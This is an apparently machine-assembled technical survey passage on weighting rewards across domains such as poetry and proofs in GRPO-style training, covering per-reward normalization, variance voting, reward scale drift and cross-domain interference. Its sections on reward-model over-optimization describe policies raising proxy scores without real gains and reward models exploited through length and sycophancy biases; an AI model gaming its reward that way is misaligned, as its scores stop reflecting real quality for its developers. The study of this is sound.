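GRPO gives each prompt's group of responses about the same weight, so a domain with three times as many prompts gets about three times the weight, provided its groups contribute as often as those of other domains. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, using a small model and 4,000 training examples in maths, factual questions, reasoning questions and film reviews. In one run each domain supplied 25% of the prompts, and in other runs a single domain supplied 75%.

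Each domain did best when it dominated the mixture, but the effects were modest. With 75% maths prompts instead of 25%, accuracy on the harder of two maths tests rose from 23.8% to 24.4%, and accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 47.4% to 46.0%. Accuracy on factual questions gained more from a larger share of factual prompts, rising from 14.9% to 16.6%. The balanced run had the best average, at 46.7%, but that average counts maths double because two of its five tests are maths tests.

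As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues multiply the rewards in a domain with share $s_d$ by $\log(1+1/s_d)$ and apply a separate weight for difficulty. They drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it would cancel these weights. Under standard GRPO, doubling every poem's reward would also double the standard deviation, leaving the advantages unchanged. A developer who wants poetry to count for more has to multiply the advantages or add poetry prompts.

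The logarithm only partly offsets the imbalance. A domain with 75% of the prompts has nine times the share of one with 8.3%, and after weighting it still has about three times the influence. Multiplying by $1/s_d$ would make their influence equal, but the logarithm had the best average accuracy on all three models tested, beating the $1/s_d$ version by 0.1 to 2.4 points. Equal influence also depends on how the developer divides the domains. If maths is split into algebra and geometry and all domains are weighted equally, maths as a whole gets twice the weight of poetry.

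Wu and colleagues found that advantages of the same size can produce very different gradients in different tasks, so even these weights don't fully determine how much each domain changes the model.

### Several rewards for one response

Developers often score the same response in several ways, for example on correctness, format and length. They usually add the scores and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this erases distinctions between responses. Suppose two responses are each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. Whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, so a response that beats its rival on both rewards gets no more credit than one that beats it on only one. (The paper's standard deviation divides by one less than the number of responses. The version used above gives −1 and 1.)

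Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

$$A = \sum_k \frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Before a last step normalizes the sums over the whole batch, a response that wins on one reward gets an advantage of 0.71, and one that wins on both gets 1.41. With equal weights, GDPO cannot separate three responses whose first rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and whose second rewards are 0, 0 and 1, although Liu, Dong and colleagues say it can. Each response totals 1, so the second reward is always one minus the first, and the two normalized rewards cancel exactly.

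A small model trained to call software tools averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and gave 76.3% of its responses in the correct format. With GDPO, those figures were 32.8% and 80.7%. When the researchers removed the standard deviation from GRPO, no response had the correct format. They attribute this failure to unstable training. The balance between the rewards can't explain it, because that balance is the same in both versions of GRPO.

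On AIME, a hard maths contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before either kind of training, so GDPO kept accuracy about the same while making answers shorter. The share of responses over the 4,000-token limit fell from 91.5% to 6.5%.

*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a plain sum of rewards weights each standardized reward by its standard deviation. Each reward can be written as $r_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k z_k$, where $z_k$ is the reward in standard deviations from its mean. GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels the means and leaves $\sum_k \sigma_k z_k$. GDPO instead gives every standardized reward a weight of 1.

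Their method, RDPO, corrects two remaining problems. The first is that when only one response in a group of eight passes, standard normalization gives it half of the total absolute advantage. RDPO sorts the rewards, compresses the large gaps between neighbours, and maps the resulting positions onto a normal curve, which makes it harder for one response to dominate. The second problem is that two rewards for much the same thing can count twice. To prevent this, RDPO then applies *whitening*, which makes the rewards uncorrelated. Bai and colleagues used RDPO in a single run on maths, code, instruction following and general writing. They report better writing and instruction following, with broadly competitive results on reasoning and code.

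Whitening also changes the relative weight of the tasks. If it works perfectly, each reward has a variance of 1 and the variance of their sum equals the number of rewards. Writing has three rewards in this run (for length, a reward model's score and a checklist) and maths has two, so writing's advantages are typically $\sqrt{3/2}$, or 1.22, times as large. The last normalization divides the whole batch by one number, which preserves this ratio, so the choice to give writing one more reward also gives it 22% more weight per response.

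Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the plain sum and change only the divisor. The variance of a sum includes every covariance between its parts, so a reward with a large scale can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, one accounts for 91.1% of the total. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations $\rho_{lm}$, which have no units:

$$A = \frac{\sum_l (r_l - \mu_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l,m}\rho_{lm}}}.$$

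Hu and colleagues used CorrGRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write code, and it averaged 51.5% over four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. But CorrGRPO's divisor doesn't change with the scale of the rewards, so multiplying all the rewards in a domain by 20 multiplies that domain's advantages by 20. With only one reward per response, the divisor is 1 and the method reduces to Dr. GRPO. Hu and colleagues trained on code, tool use and agent security separately, so their results don't show how CorrGRPO would balance a reward model for poems against a verifier for proofs.

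### Weights that don't do what they seem to

Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to make a model give more priority to correctness by lowering the weight on the length reward, which favors short answers. Cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made almost no difference; on AIME, the share of overlong responses under GRPO changed by less than half a percentage point. The length reward was so much easier to earn that the model maximized it anyway, and the effect became clear only at a weight of 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

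Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, use a similar priority in creative writing. A reward model scores the writing, and a checker tests whether it obeys requirements such as a word limit. They give the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and have no more than 15 words. One slogan breaks the rules and scores 9.0, while another follows them and scores 8.9. Their method subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from every response that breaks a rule. For a group of $n$ responses with $k$ violations, the penalty is at least

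$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the violations and $\gamma$ is a chosen margin. This puts every violation at least $\gamma$ below the new group average, so its advantage is negative. With three responses, a total score of 19, one violation that scored 8 and a margin of 1, the penalty is 4. The violation drops to 4 and the average to 5. Better writing doesn't excuse a violation, because the penalty rises with the score of the best rule-breaker.

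A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.93 on a writing benchmark and 86.7% on a test of instruction following. A fixed, equal weighting of the two rewards gave 7.13 and 84.0%. Part of the gain in writing came from filtering out uninformative groups. Without that step, the writing score was 7.34.

For open-ended tasks, the reward is often a weighted sum over a checklist, with weights that experts assign by importance. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of responses from two models to 1,300 prompts and found that about half of the criteria couldn't distinguish the responses in a group. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every response in the group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. These criteria cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, yet they carried 45% to 51% of the weight. A criterion's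 assigned importance had almost no correlation with how much the responses differed on it.

Their method, POW3R, moves weight towards the criteria that currently separate the responses, while keeping the balance between broad categories such as truthfulness and style. They test the trained models with the original weights, so the goal stays the same. POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons, though often by only about a point. Likewise, even if poetry should matter as much as proof in the finished model, giving the two domains equal weight in every update may be a poor way to reach that goal.

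### Equal say

Dividing by the standard deviation has a defence in moral philosophy. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right may want to combine the theories' scores for the options, but each theory's scale has its own zero and unit. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) treats this as the same problem as comparing people's preferences. We can't work out from Alice's and Bob's separate utilities whether the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. The paper recommends rescaling each theory's scores so that they have the same variance across the options. We can then weight each theory's scores by how likely we think the theory is to be right, and add them up. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, calls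 this *variance voting*.

GDPO's sum is the same calculation, with rewards in place of theories and sampled responses in place of options. GRPO and PopArt use the same rescaling in a slightly different situation, where the rewards for poems and proofs score different responses but the resulting updates compete over the same parameters.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors argue that equal variance is the most plausible way to give every theory an "equal say". This is appealing when the units are arbitrary, because there is then no good reason to let one score dominate. When uncorrelated scores are added, each score's correlation with the total is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two scores have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.32, so the total mostly follows the first score. With equal standard deviations, both correlations are 0.71.

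But sometimes more is at stake in one domain than in the other, and giving the two an equal say ignores that known difference. The four snow poems, for example, may be almost equally good while some of the proofs are right and others wrong. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, the book chapter that sets out the method, applies it only to theories that have interval scales but can't be compared with each other. A separate chapter covers theories that can be compared. Variance voting is therefore a reasonable default if points for poems and points for proofs have no common measure, but it discards information if they do.

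The weighting also depends on which options are used to normalize the scores. GRPO computes the variance over the few responses to one prompt, so a prompt whose responses differ trivially gets as much weight as one whose responses differ greatly. PopArt computes it over the whole domain, so a set of nearly identical poems gets small advantages, but this requires the poem prompts to share an offset. Leicht (2023) proposes making each theory's scores add up to the same total, which is meant to keep the theories' influence equal while remaining sensitive to stakes. That would not suit reward models, because adding 10 to every poem's score would change the total. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, concedes that their search for a principled method in a sense failed.

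Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization, like other methods that avoid comparing theories, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory under consideration.

Training can go wrong in the same way if the exchange rate changes between updates. With the example's multipliers of 14.1 for poems and 2 for proofs, an update that raises the average poem reward by 0.02 and lowers the proof success rate by 0.05 counts as an improvement. If poem rewards in the next batch have a standard deviation of 1 and proofs have a success rate of 10%, the multipliers become 1 and 3.3. An update that lowers the average poem reward by 0.04 and raises the proof success rate by 0.03 then also counts as an improvement. After both updates, the average poem reward and the proof success rate are each 0.02 lower than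 at the start. A fixed exchange rate, even a badly chosen one, prevents this, because two updates that both raise the same weighted sum can't leave both of its parts lower.

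## Do reward scales stay fixed while a model trains?

The balance between poems and proofs can change during training even if the developer keeps every weight fixed, because the weights multiply rewards, and the rewards change as the policy improves. *Reward scale drift* is a change during training in what a given reward, or a given difference in reward, means in a domain. The policy can cause drift because it may learn to earn reward without improving. The scorer can cause it if developers retrain a reward model, or if a judge's scores reach the top of its scale and can't rise further. A domain can also lose influence simply because the model has almost solved it.

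### When almost every proof passes

A pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the length of a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. So when nearly every proof passes, proof prompts have little effect on the model.

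Suppose half the prompts ask for proofs and half for poems, all the proof prompts have the same success rate, and the standard deviation of the poem rewards stays at 0.5. The table shows how much the proofs influence the average update relative to the poems, scaled so that the starting value is 1. The values follow from Bay and Yearick's formula for the size of an update if the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect proofs stays the same.

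| Success rate on proofs | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the proof reward | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Groups of eight with both passes and fails | 99% | 57% | 8% |
| Influence, subtracting the mean only | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Influence under GRPO, groups of eight | 1 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Influence under GRPO, very large groups | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

GRPO divides by the shrinking standard deviation, which partly compensates in very large groups. But at a 99% success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain only correct proofs, and these groups contribute nothing with or without the division.

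It can be reasonable for a domain to lose influence as its success rate rises, because at 99% it has only one percentage point left to gain. If the method only subtracts the mean, a percentage point of success on proofs counts for the same number of poem points throughout training, so the exchange rate stays fixed. Under GRPO the rate changes, and with groups of eight, a percentage point counts 1.4 times as much at 99% success as at the start. The loss of influence also partly corrects itself, because if updates for poems damage the proofs, failures reappear and the variance rises again. The loss is more worrying at a 1% success rate, where the variance is just as small but the model still has nearly everything to learn.

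*DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of prompts with only correct responses kept rising during training. Wu and colleagues found that gradients shrank in all their tasks during training, and that within each task they fell as the reward rose. But simple arithmetic still had the largest gradients in its mix of tasks, even though the larger Qwen model ended up solving 99.2% of the test problems. The calculation above is therefore better for predicting how one task's influence changes than for predicting which of two tasks has more influence.

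### Rewards that level off at different times

In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Under ordinary GRPO training, the correctness reward rose quickly and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero while correctness was rising, and rose rapidly only after correctness had largely levelled off.

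In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) trained a model to identify aircraft, flowers, cars and pets in photographs, and saw the format reward level off early instead. Each reward rose at its own speed and had its own range and ceiling. So a developer can't predict which reward will level off first just from what each one measures.

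He et al. argue that once a reward has levelled off, most of its remaining variation is noise, which normalization can magnify. In their example, normalizing each reward separately turns fluctuations of 0.05 in a levelled-off reward into advantages of 1.41. The other reward, which is still improving, gives the best response an advantage of 1.73, and the noise is large enough to rank a worse response above it.

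Both studies score each response in several ways, so neither shows the reward scales of two domains diverging. In a run that mixes poems and proofs, noise in the poem scores would not change which proof gets the higher advantage. But it would still affect the shared update under GRPO, because GRPO gives even nearly identical poems full-sized advantages.

### Higher scores without better poems

A reward model for poems has no natural upper limit, and the policy can keep raising its score after the poems have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels. As they optimized policies against the proxies, the proxy scores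 kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. (This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$, which falls throughout and reaches zero at the peak. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to $d$. Each extra proxy point therefore brings less real improvement than the one before, then none, and then harm. If a developer decides at the start that 20 points on poems are worth one correct proof, that rate becomes too generous to poems long before the poems begin to get worse. GRPO does not prevent this, because rescaling the rewards leaves the higher-scoring poem with the higher advantage.

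*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and fitted the same formula to it using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, reduced the problem with a penalty that discourages extreme scores by pulling the sum of the rewards in each batch towards zero. A policy trained on the resulting reward model wrote responses 40% shorter and had a win rate 7% higher on a standard chat test.

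Reward models still have flaws that policies exploit. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 varied prompts. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

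$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. They conclude that $K$ should grow in line with $\log M$, because going further risks over-optimization.

Their prompts included code and maths, but they fitted the law to all the prompts together. If the law also held within each domain, 100,000 comparisons would support about 1.7 times as much divergence as 1,000 would. But a single KL coefficient allows the most divergence in the domain where rewards are most widely spread, even if that domain has the least data.

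### A new reward model

One remedy for over-optimization is to collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that covering a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds instead of one raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round and the distances add up.

Each new reward model has its own zero point and unit. Comparing answers to the same prompt does not fix the new zero point relative to the old one. If a penalty keeps the average poem's score near zero, the same poem will score lower under each new reward model as the other poems improve.

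The unit changes if the new judges agree with each other more or less often than the old ones did. Suppose the old judges preferred poem A to poem B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and the new ones prefer it in 70. The gap between the poems' scores grows from 0.41 to 0.85 points. If all the poem gaps grow like this while a verifier still gives 1 for a correct proof, poetry's weight roughly doubles under a method that only subtracts the mean. GRPO would cancel the change because it also divides by the standard deviation. When judges' tastes differ, the fitted scores also depend on which other poems are in the dataset, so the gap between A and B can change even if the judges stay the same.

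### Judges that bunch their scores

When a language model marks responses out of ten, it may give nearly all of them the same mark. *AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score a model's reasoning about people's emotions in videos. When the judge scored each response separately, over 73% of the scores fell between 9 and 10, and the standard deviation of scores within a group of responses was only 4.9% of the mean. When the judge compared all the responses in a group, this rose to 13.8%.

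The model's average accuracy was 71.9% with comparative scoring and 69.8% without. The same two figures appear in the paper's test of its reward terms, where 69.8% is the average for a model that lacked one of the two new rewards. The gain may therefore not be due to the scoring method alone.

These figures describe the judge's scores at one time, not over a training run, but the scores could bunch more tightly as a policy improves. Suppose four early poems score 6, 7, 8 and 9, and four later ones score 9, 9, 9 and 10. The standard deviation falls from 1.12 to 0.43. Without normalization, poetry loses more than half its weight. Under GRPO, a one-point difference in the judge's scores counts 2.6 times as much, though that difference may now be arbitrary.

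Comparative scoring spreads the scores out again, but it may give four excellent poems the same set of scores as four terrible ones. The scores therefore no longer show whether the policy is improving.

### Drift in separate domains

Few researchers have measured drift separately for each domain. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a case similar to poems and proofs, mixing maths scored by a verifier with chat scored by a reward model. They tracked the ratio of the two gradients' lengths and reported an imbalance at different stages of training. In separate runs, the policy's responses usually became less varied during maths training and more varied during chat training. That would tend to narrow the spread of maths rewards and widen the spread of chat rewards, but they didn't test whether a point of chat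 reward meant the same thing throughout training.

To measure that, researchers would need people to judge responses from each domain at several points in one run.

### Normalizers, filters and changing weights

A running normalizer such as PopArt corrects both the offset and the unit of a whole domain, after a delay while its averages adjust. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that subtracts each prompt's mean to remove the offset and divides by the typical within-prompt spread across the whole task to correct the unit. Unlike in PopArt, arbitrary offsets between prompts therefore can't inflate the divisor.

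They compared methods on nine kinds of task with different reward functions. The average size of the advantages varied between tasks by 54% of its mean when they subtracted only the prompt's mean reward, by 34% under GRPO and by 18% with their normalizer. In the saturation example, their normalizer would leave proofs with 20% of their original influence at a 99% success rate, compared with 6% under GRPO in groups of eight. But no normalizer can distinguish a change in the reward's unit from a real change in how much responses differ in quality.

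DAPO's filter replaces groups whose rewards are all equal, but it doesn't correct the offset or the unit. In the saturation example, if the replacements come from the whole mixture, poems make up 93% of the batch when the success rate on proofs reaches 99%. If the developer instead replaces each dropped proof group with another proof group, proofs keep 71% of their original influence. A percentage point of success on proofs then counts about 18 times as much as it did when the success rate was 50%.

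Keeping a nearly solved domain in the batch is also expensive. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one pass and one fail on a prompt takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

responses, which is 3 at a success rate of 50% and 100 at 99%.

The evidence on whether filtering helps is mixed. *DAPO* reports that training with filtering reached the same performance in fewer steps. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and filtering then held back further improvement. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on prompts with a success rate below 50%, filtering strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the pull towards right ones.

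SAW, a method from He and colleagues, changes the reward weights as training proceeds. It weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward that has levelled off near its maximum counts for less. On a tool-calling benchmark, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 36.3% to 36.4% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

Using SAW to balance domains would bring the offset problem back. If poem rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.5. Adding 10 to every reward cuts that ratio to 0.045, though the poems are the same. He et al. acknowledge this sensitivity. SAW also doesn't correct for differences in units. Multiplying a reward by 20 leaves its weight unchanged, so its contribution to the total grows 20-fold unless another step normalizes it.

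### Keeping some old poems

A developer could also keep a fixed set of poems and proofs, called *anchors*, and rescore them at intervals. Gao and colleagues did something similar once, after their experiments. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

Suppose the anchor poems' scores had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 under the old reward model, and have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1 under the new one. A poem that now scores 13 is one standard deviation above the anchors' mean, so its score on the old scale is 2.5. This corrects the offset and the unit, provided the new model has only shifted and stretched the old scores. If it ranks the anchors differently, no conversion of this kind will recover the old scores. Anchoring also preserves the original relation between the poem and proof scales, even if that relation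 was arbitrary.

Rescoring anchors can't detect over-optimization, because a frozen reward model always gives the same poems the same scores, however badly the policy is exploiting it. The developer would have to ask people to compare new poems with the anchors. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new poem 90% of the time but they prefer it only 60% of the time, a predicted lead of 2.20 points is really 0.41.

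## Does training on one domain cost the other?

If a model's proofs get worse while it trains on proofs and poems together, the two skills may require conflicting parameter changes, or the poem rewards may be so large that they dominate every update. Rescaling the rewards would fix the second problem. If the skills conflict, rescaling would only change which one gets worse.

### Conflict and scale

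Write $g_{\text{proof}}$ and $g_{\text{poem}}$ for the gradients of average reward in the two domains, and let $c$ be the weight that the training method gives to poem reward. If an update changes the parameters by a small multiple $\eta$ of $g_{\text{proof}} + c\,g_{\text{poem}}$, the average proof reward changes by about

$$\eta\,\big(\|g_{\text{proof}}\|^2 + c\; g_{\text{proof}}\cdot g_{\text{poem}}\big).$$

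The first term is the improvement on proofs from training on proofs, and it is never negative. The second is the effect of training on poems, and its sign depends only on the angle between the two gradients. Researchers usually report the cosine of that angle, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the poem and proof gradients each have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.1. If $c = 1$, proofs still improve, but by 0.9η instead of η. If we multiply the poem rewards by 20 and the method doesn't rescale them, the change becomes $\eta(1 - 2) = -\eta$, and proofs get worse. The gradients conflict only mildly, but the scale of the poem rewards makes the conflict serious. If the cosine were zero, no choice of scale would cause this kind of harm.

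Training on poems can also hurt performance on proofs, even when the skills don't conflict, by using up part of a fixed training budget. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, their largest model's accuracy rose from 49.2% to 50.7% on programming but fell from 59.0% to 53.0% on a number puzzle. In their maths-only mix, accuracy rose from 99.2% to 99.6% on simple arithmetic but fell from 41.4% to 34.2% on the hardest dataset. The tasks that got worse also got less practice, so these losses are not evidence that the skills conflict. Wu and colleagues add that large gradients in one task can force developers to lower the learning rate for every task, which slows learning on the others.

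### Maths and chat under one scorer or two

Yin and colleagues ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on maths and chat. Every main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model without instruction training, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training algorithm. They varied the source of the prompts and the scorer separately. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many academic subjects, or chat requests on topics such as travel and teaching. The scorer was either a verifier or a reward model that never saw the correct answer.

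Two of their tests matter most here. MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems. AlpacaEval gives the model general instructions, and a judge model compares its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for answer length.

| Training prompts | Scorer | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
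| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Half maths, half chat | Verifier for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 |

Chat training improved maths scores almost as much as maths training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about maths or statistics. The improvement was mostly in reasoning. The share of problems with a reasoning error fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, while formatting errors were rare from the start. Maths training did slightly better on the hardest contest problems, with 14.3% correct against 11.7% for chat training. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results, scoring 81.0 on MATH500 after chat training and 82.4 after maths training.

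Maths training also improved chat, but some of that gain may come from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, a second chat test, 25.6% of the model's answers hit the length limit before training and 3.2% did after maths training.

Using maths for half the prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 54.0. The drop seems to come more from a shortage of chat training than from a conflict between the two domains. A run on 3,000 chat prompts alone, with half as many updates, reached only 46.4, so the maths prompts did not cancel out the chat training.

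The last two rows of the table bear most directly on the question of reward scale. Replacing the reward model with a verifier on the maths half seems to raise the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lower the AlpacaEval score by 7.5. But 2.4 points is only 12 problems, and when Yin and colleagues repeated the run that used one reward model, it scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 52.5 on AlpacaEval. The maths gain may therefore be noise. The AlpacaEval loss is harder to dismiss, though they ran the version with the verifier only once, and the two versions scored almost the same on Arena-Hard (76.6 and 76.3).

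Two things changed between those rows, and either could have lowered the chat score. The maths half no longer used a scorer that rewards good explanations as well as correct answers. In the maths-only runs, the same replacement lowered AlpacaEval from 34.3 to 29.9. The chat half also carried less weight, because Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 in the run with two scorers but not in the run with one. How much less depends on how widely those scores vary. They tried no other divisor, so some of the 7.5 points could be due to that choice. Repeating the run with divisors of 5 and 80 would do much to show whether they are.

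They also trained in two full stages of 5,000 prompts each. Maths followed by chat gave 83.2 on MATH500 and 48.8 on AlpacaEval, and chat followed by maths gave 80.4 and 52.2. Each domain did better when it came first. Both AlpacaEval scores are well below the 61.2 from chat alone, which suggests that maths training hurts chat performance in either order. On Arena-Hard, however, the two orders scored 80.3 and 80.2, slightly above the 79.4 from chat alone.

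None of these tests measures how well a model writes poetry. About 13% of the chat prompts concerned arts, literature and entertainment, but both open-ended tests measure how well a model answers general requests.

### When chat training damages maths

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) and got a very different result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, with an online version of DPO, in which a scorer ranks pairs of the policy's own responses. A verifier scored the maths and a reward model scored the chat.

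| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Chat training lowered this model's MATH500 score by 12 points, and when it followed maths training, it erased all of the gains from the maths stage. Mismatched reward units cannot be the cause, because only one scorer was used at a time and DPO uses only its ranking of the two responses. Training on both domains together avoided nearly all of the damage. The very high chat scores after two stages are less impressive than they look, because the later chat stage used 100,000 prompts, while the chat-only run used 1,000.

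Lanchantin and colleagues still had to decide how to weigh maths against chat, even after discarding the units of the two rewards. They put twice as many maths prompts as chat prompts in the mixed run, because about half of the maths prompts produced only right answers or only wrong ones and so gave no pair. To choose which saved version of the model to keep, they averaged each version's maths reward with its length-adjusted reward-model score. That average counts one point from the reward model as equal to one correct answer.

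Chat training improved maths in Yin and colleagues' study but damaged it in Lanchantin and colleagues'. The starting models differed, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues also trained a smaller Llama model that already followed instructions, and its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 47.2 after chat training. The reward models also differed. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may capture some correctness, while Lanchantin and colleagues saw their chat responses grow longer during training and blame their reward model's bias towards length. Their chat run also made about 47 passes over its prompts, compared with 15 in the other study. Over-optimization of a weaker reward model would fit these facts, but nobody has tested the differences one at a time.

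### An experiment with creative writing

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, by Siyu Ding, Deyi Xiong and Lei Yang, comes closer to poems and proofs because one of its four domains is creative writing. They trained another small Qwen model with GRPO on code, maths, question answering and writing, in that order, using 5,120 examples of each. At each stage they kept the version that did best on the current domain. The first three columns below show the percentage correct, and the last shows a judge model's rating on a writing test.

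| Stage | Maths | Code | Questions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Then maths | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Then question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Then writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Then a short return to maths | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |
| All four together instead | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 |

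The maths score fell by 8.83 points after the maths stage, and 6.59 of those points were lost during training on question answering. This is strong evidence against reward scale as the cause, because each stage used only one domain's rewards and question answering has the same pass-or-fail reward as maths. Training on writing, which has a quite different scorer, lowered the maths score less. A short refresh on maths then recovered nearly all the lost points and lowered the writing score by about half a point.

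The researchers also trained a separate copy of the original model on each domain. Training on creative writing alone lowered the maths score from 43.19 to 39.78, and training on maths alone lowered the writing score from 82.44 to 81.38. Each result comes from a single run. The same judge model supplied the writing rewards and scored the writing test, so part of the writing gain may reflect that model's scoring biases.

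Training the original model on question answering raised its maths score from 43.19 to 55.31, but the same training after the maths stage lowered it. Whether two domains conflict therefore depends on what the model has already learned, and a table of which domains conflict could go out of date during a single training run.

The gradients gave no warning. In the run on all four domains together, the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed near zero throughout, so the formula above predicts almost no harm. But that formula only covers very small steps. For a whole stage of training that changes the parameters by $\delta$, the change in maths loss is

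$$\Delta L = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the maths loss at the start of the stage and $\kappa$ is the average curvature of that loss in the direction of the change. A model that has just finished training on maths sits near the bottom of a valley, where $g$ is close to zero and sideways moves tend to lead uphill. A small move up a steep side can do a lot of damage. If the curvature stays the same, twice the distance does four times the damage. Reward scale can matter here as well, because in a mixed run a larger unit for writing would move the model further in writing's direction, and this could harm maths even if the gradients were at right angles.

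Ding and colleagues then looked for where the domains interfere. Training on one domain barely changed most parameters, and the neurons that changed most differed from domain to domain. The neurons that were most *active* overlapped much more. Maths and question answering shared about 68% of the most active tenth of neurons in each layer. Writing overlapped least with the other domains, at 42% to 46%, but two random selections would share only 10%. This matches the order of the damage to maths, though one sequence of four domains is little evidence for a general rule.

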